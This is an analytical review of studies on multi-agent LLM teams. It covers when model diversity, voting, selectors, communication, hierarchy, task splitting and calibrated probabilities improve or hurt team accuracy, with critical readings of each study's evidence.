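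If copies add so little, adding one different model can help more than adding many copies. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two varied agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. The agents ran on small models and could differ in model, instructions or tools. Giving agents different personas was less effective. On grade-school mathematics, two agents with different personas got 87.3% right by voting, while 16 with the same persona got 89.7%.

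Models from different companies still share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the best available models for a team may therefore also mean choosing the most similar ones. Part of this pattern could come from errors in the answer key, since accurate models that all gave the correct answer where the key was wrong would count as sharing a mistake.

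When models share mistakes, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

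### One right answer or an average of many

How much variety helps depends on how the task combines the team members' work. In Steiner's classification, a task is disjunctive if one correct member can be enough, provided the team recognises the right answer. It is compensatory if the team averages its members' judgements, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. In 1907, Francis Galton analysed the classic example, a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but their median was within 0.8% of the true weight.

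Fortuna and Bertalanič tested teams of up to 30 agents on both kinds of task. The disjunctive tasks were five sets of questions with definite answers. The figures below are averages over 13 models.

| Questions | One agent right | At least one of 30 right | Change in vote accuracy from 2 to 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 34.3% | 54.4% | +0.3 points |
| The same with larger numbers | 18.0% | 28.9% | +1.0 |
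| Competition mathematics | 29.7% | 47.1% | +1.3 |
| Hard general knowledge | 52.4% | 67.7% | +0.8 |
| Science | 83.1% | 88.4% | +0.8 |

Voting barely helped because a large team of copies settles on the model's most common answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time. Among thirty copies, at least one will almost certainly be right, but the wrong answer will usually win the vote. On a question with those percentages reversed, the right answer will usually win. Adding copies therefore makes the outcome of each vote more predictable but doesn't make the team much more accurate overall.

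Most of these models had to answer before explaining. The two that reasoned first anyway gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from a vote among thirty, perhaps because their reasoning varied.

Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own helped far more than voting. On grade-school mathematics, teams of five improved from 34.1% to 61.9%. But agents gained about as much from one teammate (26.5 points) as from 29 (26.6 points). Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a chance to think again, an effect the experiment didn't test separately.

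The compensatory task used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Averaging reduces an agent's random error but not the bias that all copies of its model share:

average squared error = bias² + random variation / N

Bias made up about 87% of the squared error. If one agent's squared error is 100, five copies can reduce it to 87 + 13/5 = 89.6, and no number of copies can bring it below 87. Thirty copies were within a factor of ten of the reference answer on 33.4% of the problems, compared with 31.6% for one agent. Some reference answers were implausible, but removing the doubtful problems did not change the pattern.

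Mixing models worked much better on these estimates. A team of five small models from different developers had an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 28, while the best of the five alone had an error of 1.80. Thirty copies of Qwen3-14B, the strongest single model by this measure, had an average error of 1.57. The more varied team therefore clearly beat the better agents on average error, although another larger model, Phi-4-14B, came within a factor of ten slightly more often.

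On questions with definite answers, mixed teams still lost to their strongest member. The best combination of five models got 83.2% right by voting, while its strongest member got 86.8% alone. Weaker members can outvote a stronger one, much as non-experts diluted an expert's ranking in the survival tasks. Averaging estimates, by contrast, can give the right answer even when every member is wrong. If one estimate is ten times too high and another ten times too low, their geometric mean is exactly right, and the team doesn't need to know which estimate to trust.

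### How good does the selector have to be?

Where averaging makes no sense, as with an essay or a program, a team can have someone choose its best answer. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, call the limit that this choice places on a team the selection bottleneck. They model the quality of the final answer as

Q = s × O + (1 − s) × M

M is the average quality of the members' answers, and O is the expected quality of the best one. The selector's quality is s, which is 0 for a random choice and 1 for always finding the best answer. The alternative is a team of copies of the best model, whose answers all have quality μ, so it doesn't matter which one the selector picks. The varied team wins if s exceeds

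s* = (μ − M) / (O − M)

Suppose the copies' answers score 80, and the varied team's answers average 70 but the best one usually scores 90. The threshold is then (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5. In a pilot study with eight tasks, the researchers estimated the threshold at 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.65.

The assumption that copies give equally good answers makes variety look better than it is. In the table above, thirty copies were much more likely than one to include a right answer. If the best of the copies' answers has quality O_c, the threshold becomes

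s* = (μ − M) / [(μ − M) + (O − O_c)]

If O_c is 85, the threshold in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the copies' best answer is as good as the varied team's, no selector can give the varied team an advantage.

The main experiment used 42 open-ended tasks, including fiction, policy questions and debugging. Judges compared each team's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team did as well as one Opus agent.

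| Team | How it reached its answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges chose | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges chose | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges chose | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members voted | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Another model blended the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

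The voting team was varied, but the answers it chose were only about as good as those of one Opus agent, so it gained nothing from having three models. Maryanskyy and colleagues call this chance level, which doesn't mean that the members were guessing.

The original judges chose the winning answers and also scored them, which favours the teams they chose for. With independent judges, the varied team's lead over a single Opus agent shrank from 31 points to 11. DeepSeek was the only original judge whose developer hadn't also made one of the agents, and it scored the three copies of Opus (0.619) slightly higher than the varied team (0.595).

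The researchers also report no score for GPT-5.4 or Gemini alone. If the judges preferred Gemini's answers to Opus's, a team could win by submitting Gemini's answer every time, without any benefit from variety. The same preference might explain the best result in the table, where the weaker Haiku replaced GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognise, but they hadn't planned this comparison and present it as exploratory.

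Blending doesn't always do poorly, either. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), blending several models' answers worked better than having a model choose one. In the newer experiment, Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus, wrote the blended answers in a single round, so its limits may have contributed to the losses.

### When a quality gap outweighs variety

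A varied team can also lose because some of its members are too weak. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, had a model blend six answers to each request and compared the result with a reference answer from GPT-4. The blend won 59.1% of the comparisons when the answers came from six different models, and 65.7% when all six came from the best of those models. On its own, the best model won 53.1%, but the six models averaged only 37%. The gain from 53.1% to 65.7% also shows that answers from copies of one model can differ enough to be worth combining.

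In over 70 combinations of smaller models and temperature settings, both quality and variety improved the blended answer, but quality mattered more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the members' average accuracy raised the result by 2.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the benchmark, while a one-standard-deviation increase in variety raised it by 1.4 to 2.8 points.

Small differences in skill can decide whether adding another model helps. Li, Lin and colleagues blended 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on general-knowledge questions, then added a second model. A model about as accurate as Qwen improved the result by around 2%, while one that was 5% less accurate reduced it by more than 1.5%.

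A strong agent can benefit from weaker teammates. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents worked on long tasks and shared notes through a hub. The weaker models gained most from mixed teams, but even Kimi, the strongest, scored a few points higher than alone. Each agent kept working on its own solution, so it could use a helpful note without accepting an average of everyone's answers.

### Do stronger models and larger teams have fewer ideas?

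For tasks such as brainstorming, a range of ideas is part of the goal. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had teams write research proposals on 20 topics, with 50 separate discussions per topic. They conclude that strongly aligned models (those trained extensively to behave as their developers want), hierarchy and larger teams narrow the range of ideas.

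They measure this range with the Vendi Score, which is roughly the number of distinct ideas in a set. Software first rates how similar each pair of proposals is and puts the ratings in a table. The score is then

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that table divided by the number of proposals. Two identical proposals give eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and a score of 1. Two completely different ones give 0.5 and 0.5 and a score of 2, and two with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. The score agreed with the majority of five human experts in 87% of comparisons.

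The main teams all ran on DeepSeek-V3 and differed in the roles the agents played. Another run of DeepSeek-V3 read 60 proposals from each kind of team and gave each proposal a score out of 10.

| Roles | Vendi Score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| A leader and collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
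| Senior researchers, no set roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The experts' proposals varied the least but scored highest on average for both overall quality and novelty, though lowest for workability. The experts may be the better team for someone who needs a single proposal. Someone who can compare many proposals and keep the best might prefer the students, but average grades don't show which team produced the best single idea. People checked the measure of variety but not the grades, which came from the same model that wrote the proposals.

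The evidence about hierarchy is inconsistent. In the table, teams with a leader produced a wider range of ideas than senior researchers without set roles. In a separate analysis that scored each topic by itself, teams with a leader scored lower, at 2.29 against 3.09 for those without. But another comparison in the same paper implies a score of 1.66 for the teams without set roles, which would put the teams with a leader ahead again. Seniority alone doesn't seem to narrow the range, since senior agents produced slightly more varied ideas than junior ones when they worked as equals.

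Larger teams didn't narrow the range either. The score per topic rose from 3.09 to 3.32 as teams grew from three agents to seven. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47. But every score covered 50 proposals, one from each discussion, whatever the size of the team, so there was little reason to expect it to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

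Whether a stronger model's ideas are less varied depends on which teams one compares. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.1's ideas were 46% less varied than DeepSeek-V3's when the agents played experts from different fields. That percentage uses a DeepSeek score of 3.09, which the paper elsewhere lists for senior researchers without set roles. The score it lists there for experts from different fields is 2.20, which would make the difference about 25%. When the agents played PhD students, the two models' ideas were about equally varied.

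## When do better messages help a team?

An optional message board produced one of the largest gains from communication in any of these experiments. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model work in separate workspaces on the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each function turned six numbers into one, but only three of the six affected the result. For each function, an agent could look up the outputs for eight inputs of its choice, then had to write a program to predict the rest.

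An agent's score was 1 / (1 + mean squared error), so perfect predictions scored 1 and always answering zero scored about 0.5. In half of the runs, the prompt contained one extra sentence saying that a shared message board was available. That sentence didn't mention other agents or ask anyone to post, and the score depended only on an agent's own predictions. But the agents had a lot to gain from sharing observations, because together they could collect 40 of each function instead of eight.

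The researchers tested 13 models, eight of which appear here.

| Model | Score without board | Messages per run | Change in score with board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.104 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.113 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.315 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.006 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.015 |
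| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.023 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0.0 | +0.001 |

Across all 13 models, those that scored higher without the board tended to post more messages, with a correlation of 0.76 in the published averages. But only Argon, Sol and Astra gained much from the board. Argon, Fable and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had nearly the same score without it, yet Argon posted about six times as many messages as the other two and was the only one of the three to improve substantially. It rose from third place without the board to first place with it, with a score of 0.943.

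The number of messages doesn't explain Argon's lead either, since Astra posted more and gained a third as much. Timing may explain it. In one run, Astra's agents used seven of their eight queries per function before sharing any results, which left little to coordinate. In an Argon run on the same functions, an agent asked the others early on to hold their queries until it had found which inputs mattered, and they then divided the remaining queries. Similarly, a single opening message from o3 helped weaker partners in the mazes. Fable's agents mostly checked an empty board, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end, too late to help anyone.

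The board clearly caused the gains, because the same models worked on the same functions with and without it. The explanation for Argon's larger gain is less certain, because it rests on a few runs that the researchers read closely and on labels that GPT-6 Astra gave the messages and no person checked. The researchers could test this explanation by letting Argon's agents post only after they had used most of their queries.

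Agents also needed a reason to keep talking. When Sol's agents had 16 queries per function, they posted about 3.5 messages per run before reading anything from another agent, whether or not they shared functions. After that, they posted 31.8 more if they shared all their functions and 7.7 more if they shared none. With 32 queries each, Sol's and Astra's gains largely disappeared, since each agent could manage alone. Although agents had the most to gain from pooling when they had only four queries, they gained little because they tended to post broad requests for advice and rarely noticed that they were working on the same functions.

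### Work that splits into parts

In the message-board experiment, every agent could do the whole task alone. Many teams instead divide a task, and whether this helps depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team, using the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. The current version covers 260 configurations (combinations of model, team design and benchmark), with nine models and six benchmarks. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes the first version, which had 180.

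In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and software joined their outputs. In the other teams, agents exchanged messages with a coordinator, with each other, or both. The table shows five of the benchmarks. The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, so the 80.8% gain in finance is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change, team without messages | Change, best team with messages |
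|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

On all five, the best team with messages did better than the team without them. The well-known loss of 70% therefore came from a team whose members didn't communicate, and communication recovered part of that loss. In finance, most of the gain came from working in parallel, and messages added less. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of messages, because agents that communicated could also check each other's work, while nobody compared the agents' outputs in the teams without messages.

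Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between finance and Minecraft to whether the work can be split. In a financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another looks for regulatory news and a third studies the effects on operations. A single agent making a diorite wall in Minecraft looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs hardly needed doing. Each crafting step also changes what is available for the next, so the agents couldn't usefully work at the same time.

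This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it by reading records of the runs and didn't measure how easily each task could be split. Their task complexity score doesn't distinguish the two cases, since finance scores 0.41 and Minecraft 0.42.

They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. It fits Minecraft and the software repairs, and they report that it held for 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But in office tasks, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, one kind of team did slightly better than a single agent. On a sixth benchmark, of command-line tasks, a single agent did about as well as in finance (34.4%), yet teams with a coordinator did 19.2% worse.

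The statistics behind the 45% rule are also weaker than they appear. In the researchers' formula for predicting success, the benefit of extra agents changes with the single agent's success rate P roughly as

0.040 − 0.236 × P

with P measured in standard deviations from its average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to about 45%. But the 0.040 is uncertain enough that it could be zero or negative, so the threshold could be quite different. The researchers say that the rule survives a stricter test that allows for having only six benchmarks. What survives is a different term in the formula, which says that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well. The term with the 0.236, which the rule depends on, doesn't.

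The study doesn't show whether sending more messages helps. The researchers fit a curve in which success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn, and suggest that further messages mostly repeat what the agents already know. But multiplying each design's messages per turn by its number of turns gives about the same total, 11 messages, for all three kinds of team that communicated. The curve also predicts a 33% success rate for teams with both a coordinator and direct messages, which actually succeeded 45% of the time.

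The content of the messages seems to predict a team's gain better. On the finance and office tasks, the researchers estimated how much agents reduced their uncertainty by exchanging messages. Teams gained more over single agents when this reduction was larger (r = 0.71). In Minecraft, where every agent could already see the inventory, the correlation was only 0.18, which could be due to chance.

### Can the work itself be checked?

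Poor communication may not hurt a team's work if the product has to meet strict rules. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, tested this with prompts that told every agent it was very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. Teams of three then wrote computer games, and teams of five developed research ideas.

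GPT-4o-mini measured communication by labelling each part of a message as a question, disagreement, suggestion or acknowledgment. In GPT-4o's coding teams, the first three categories rose from 44% to 93% of the labels. The agents had almost stopped accepting each other's contributions, although their messages may still have been informative. A language model measured results in both coding and research by counting the milestones each team reached.

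| Model | Coding, normal prompt | Coding, unpleasant | Research, normal prompt | Research, unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 | 10.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 5.8 |

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that code protects a team because it has to follow syntax rules and meet the specification, however the programmers treat each other. Research ideas have no such constraints. The contrast is strong for GPT-4o, which lost 13% of its milestones in coding and 66% in research. It is weaker for Grok-3, which lost 24% and 31%, and Claude lost nothing in either. DeepSeek's 18% loss in coding wasn't statistically significant, but with only five coding tasks the test could easily have missed a real effect. The paper also lists a higher baseline for DeepSeek's coding, which would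 raise the loss to 27%.

Part of the damage came from the insulting adjectives. When the researchers instead described the agents as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus, GPT-4o's research teams recovered to 8.9 milestones, but Grok-3 and DeepSeek improved very little.

Formal rules can't fully explain the protection either. Khatua and colleagues studied pairs of coding agents whose code also had to pass tests, and poor coordination still hurt them badly. But those agents couldn't see each other's code, whereas the teams in the personality experiment edited one shared file. An agent that can read its teammates' work depends less on their messages about it. To separate the effect of the shared file from that of formal rules, the experiment would have to compare teams that share a file with teams that work in separate files.

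When nobody can check the work, even a specific request for improvement may do harm. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had teams of five agents write business reports on 43 gaming laptops, based on product specifications and customer reviews. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. In the flat teams, the manager could only comment and pass the work along. In the hierarchical teams, the manager could return work up to twice with instructions on what to fix. For each laptop, both teams used the same models in the same roles.

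Five language models scored the reports from 1 to 5. Utility was the average of three scores, for how practical the advice was, how well the report explained the causes of problems, and how much strategic depth it had. The flat teams averaged 4.715 for utility and the hierarchical teams 4.621. The effect size, d, was 0.42 (p = 0.009), which is the average difference between the paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The difference was fairly consistent, but it was less than a tenth of a point. The flat teams also scored higher for clarity (d = 0.34), though that result depended more on which judges the researchers included.

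Before any revision, the hierarchical teams' reports were about as good as the flat teams' on measures such as length, vocabulary and the number of hedging words like "may" and "could". When the manager sent work back, the writer typically kept 88% of its draft and added qualifications. The final hierarchical reports had 53% more hedging words relative to their length, and the hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens. In the 11 cases where the manager never sent anything back, the hierarchical reports were no worse.

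Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager with this authority helps when it can verify the work and does harm when it can only give an opinion. The experiment supports only the claim about harm. Software checked the technical specifications in the reports and found them all correct in 85 of the 86, so there were almost no factual errors for a manager to catch. The judges may also dislike hedging more than readers do. Two people compared the reports for 20 laptops and preferred the flat team's in only 21 of 39 choices, and they often disagreed with each other.

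### Making probabilities trustworthy

A message is also more useful if its recipient knows how far to trust it. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) returned to the maze task, in which each partner sees half of the map, and compared different kinds of short messages. An agent could send only its preferred move, or a probability that each of the four possible moves was correct.

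An example shows why sending probabilities can be better than sending recommendations. Alice and Bob each see a digit, 0 or 1, and the right action is A unless both digits are 0. Suppose both are 0 with probability 15%, and the other three combinations are equally likely. A is Alice's best guess whatever she sees, so Bob learns nothing from her recommendation. If she instead sends the probability that A is right, she sends 100% when she sees a 1 and about 65% when she sees a 0. Bob can then work out her digit, so the team always chooses correctly.

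This works only when different facts lead to different probabilities, which they didn't in the earlier example of two coins. The probabilities also have to be calibrated, which means that the moves an agent rates at 70% turn out to be right about 70% of the time. Language models are often overconfident, and they may also drift towards whatever their partner has just said. Shi and colleagues describe both distortions, for a choice between two actions, with

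reported probability = ½ + c × (p − ½) + λ × (q − ½)

where p is what the agent should report, q is its partner's previous message, c is larger than 1 if the agent is overconfident, and λ is the pull towards the partner. If p is 60%, q is 80%, c is 1 and λ is 0.5, the agent reports 75%. Someone who knows q, c and λ can work backwards from 75% to 60%. Someone who doesn't know q can't, because the same 75% could reflect the agent's own evidence.

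The researchers' method learns this kind of correction from examples:

1. They collect 100 practice mazes for which they know the correct moves.
2. One agent looks at its half of the map and states a probability for each move.
3. A small neural network learns to predict the correct move from the stated probabilities and the partner's previous message, if there is one. It never sees the map.
4. The network's corrected probabilities go to the partner, which states its own probabilities in turn.
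5. A new network learns to correct those, and so on for four rounds.

On new mazes, the agents go through the same four rounds for every move, and the trained networks correct each message. The team then makes the move with the highest probability in the last corrected message, and one wrong move ends the attempt.

The researchers tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on 30 mazes with ten attempts each. Sending uncorrected probabilities worked no better than sending a preferred move for three of the four models, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. With the corrections, every model solved at least twice as many mazes after four rounds as with uncorrected probabilities.

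A small improvement in accuracy per move can double a team's success rate, because every move has to be right. The shortest possible route in these mazes has ten moves. A team that gets each move right 80% of the time completes such a route 11% of the time, while a team that gets each move right 86% of the time completes it 22% of the time.

Some of the improvement also had little to do with communication. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a simple rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal chances of down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this worked about as well as the trained networks. For GPT-5, the networks did slightly better after several rounds, which suggests its agents made some use of the corrected probabilities. Even with corrections, all the models did far worse than small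 networks trained specifically on these mazes.

Longer messages didn't help. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano sent their partner a full written response, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it had the whole map. This doesn't show that free conversation is generally worse than probabilities, because the agents saw only their partner's latest response and were told to hurry. In the earlier maze experiments, partners could talk for up to 50 turns, and the better models did well.

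### Knowing what the others are doing

Agents that divide a task may also need to know where their own part ends. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, tested this with 300 artificial credit memos, which banks use to decide on loans. A single agent checked each memo against six requirements, such as giving the same income for the applicant throughout. In the team, three copies of the same model checked two requirements each and didn't communicate.

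Some of the errors came with a convincing explanation. For example, one memo gave the applicant's monthly income as 37,000 Taiwan dollars but used 31,700 in a calculation, supposedly because the lower figure excluded overtime. The table shows how many of these explained errors the reviewers caught and how often they raised a false alarm.

| Model | Explained errors caught, one agent | Explained errors caught, team | False alarms, one agent | False alarms, team | False alarms, team told what others check |
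|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.9% | 64.2% | 16.0% | 25.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 73.4% | 81.7% | 4.7% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.0% | 89.1% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Teams caught more of these errors with three of the four models, and the gain met the study's strict statistical standard for two of them. They raised more false alarms with all four, and the increase met the standard for three. Overall accuracy, counting both kinds of mistake equally, changed by at most two percentage points, but the teams used more than twice as many tokens.

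Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. In these memos, 37% of the requirements had been violated. If only 2% had been violated, missing an error would have to be 11 to 38 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the model, for the team to be worth using instead of one agent.

Many of the added false alarms came from agents that didn't know what their colleagues were checking. With Sonnet, the agent that checked whether the income was consistent often objected to a sentence that added a housing allowance. That sentence belonged to another agent's requirement, and a single agent that saw all six requirements didn't make this mistake. False alarms fell for both Claude models when the prompt listed the other agents' requirements, though the reduction met the strict standard only for Sonnet. Like the three-line protocol in the company game, this instruction is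 easy to add and helps some models much more than others.

A team also has to do better than simpler uses of the same money. Liu ran the single agent three times on each memo and flagged a requirement if any of the three runs did. This was more accurate than the team for both Claude models, at 95.0% against 92.6% for Haiku and 100.0% against 98.9% for Sonnet.

### Conditions that favour communication

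| Communication is more likely to help when | Supporting study | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work on the same problem and start coordinating before they use up their resources | Eichhorn and colleagues | The explanation for the best model's lead rests on a few runs |
| The task splits into parts that agents can do at the same time | Kim and colleagues | There were only six benchmarks, and nobody measured how easily each could be split |
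| The product has to follow formal rules, which limits the damage from poor communication | Keluskar and colleagues | There were only five coding tasks, and the agents also shared a file |
| Managers ask for revisions because of something they can verify | Agachan and colleagues | The study shows only that revisions based on opinion can do harm |
| Stated probabilities match how often the agent is right | Shi and colleagues | For one model, a simple rule about directions worked about as well |
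| Each agent knows what the others are checking | Liu | The benefit was clear for only one of the four models |
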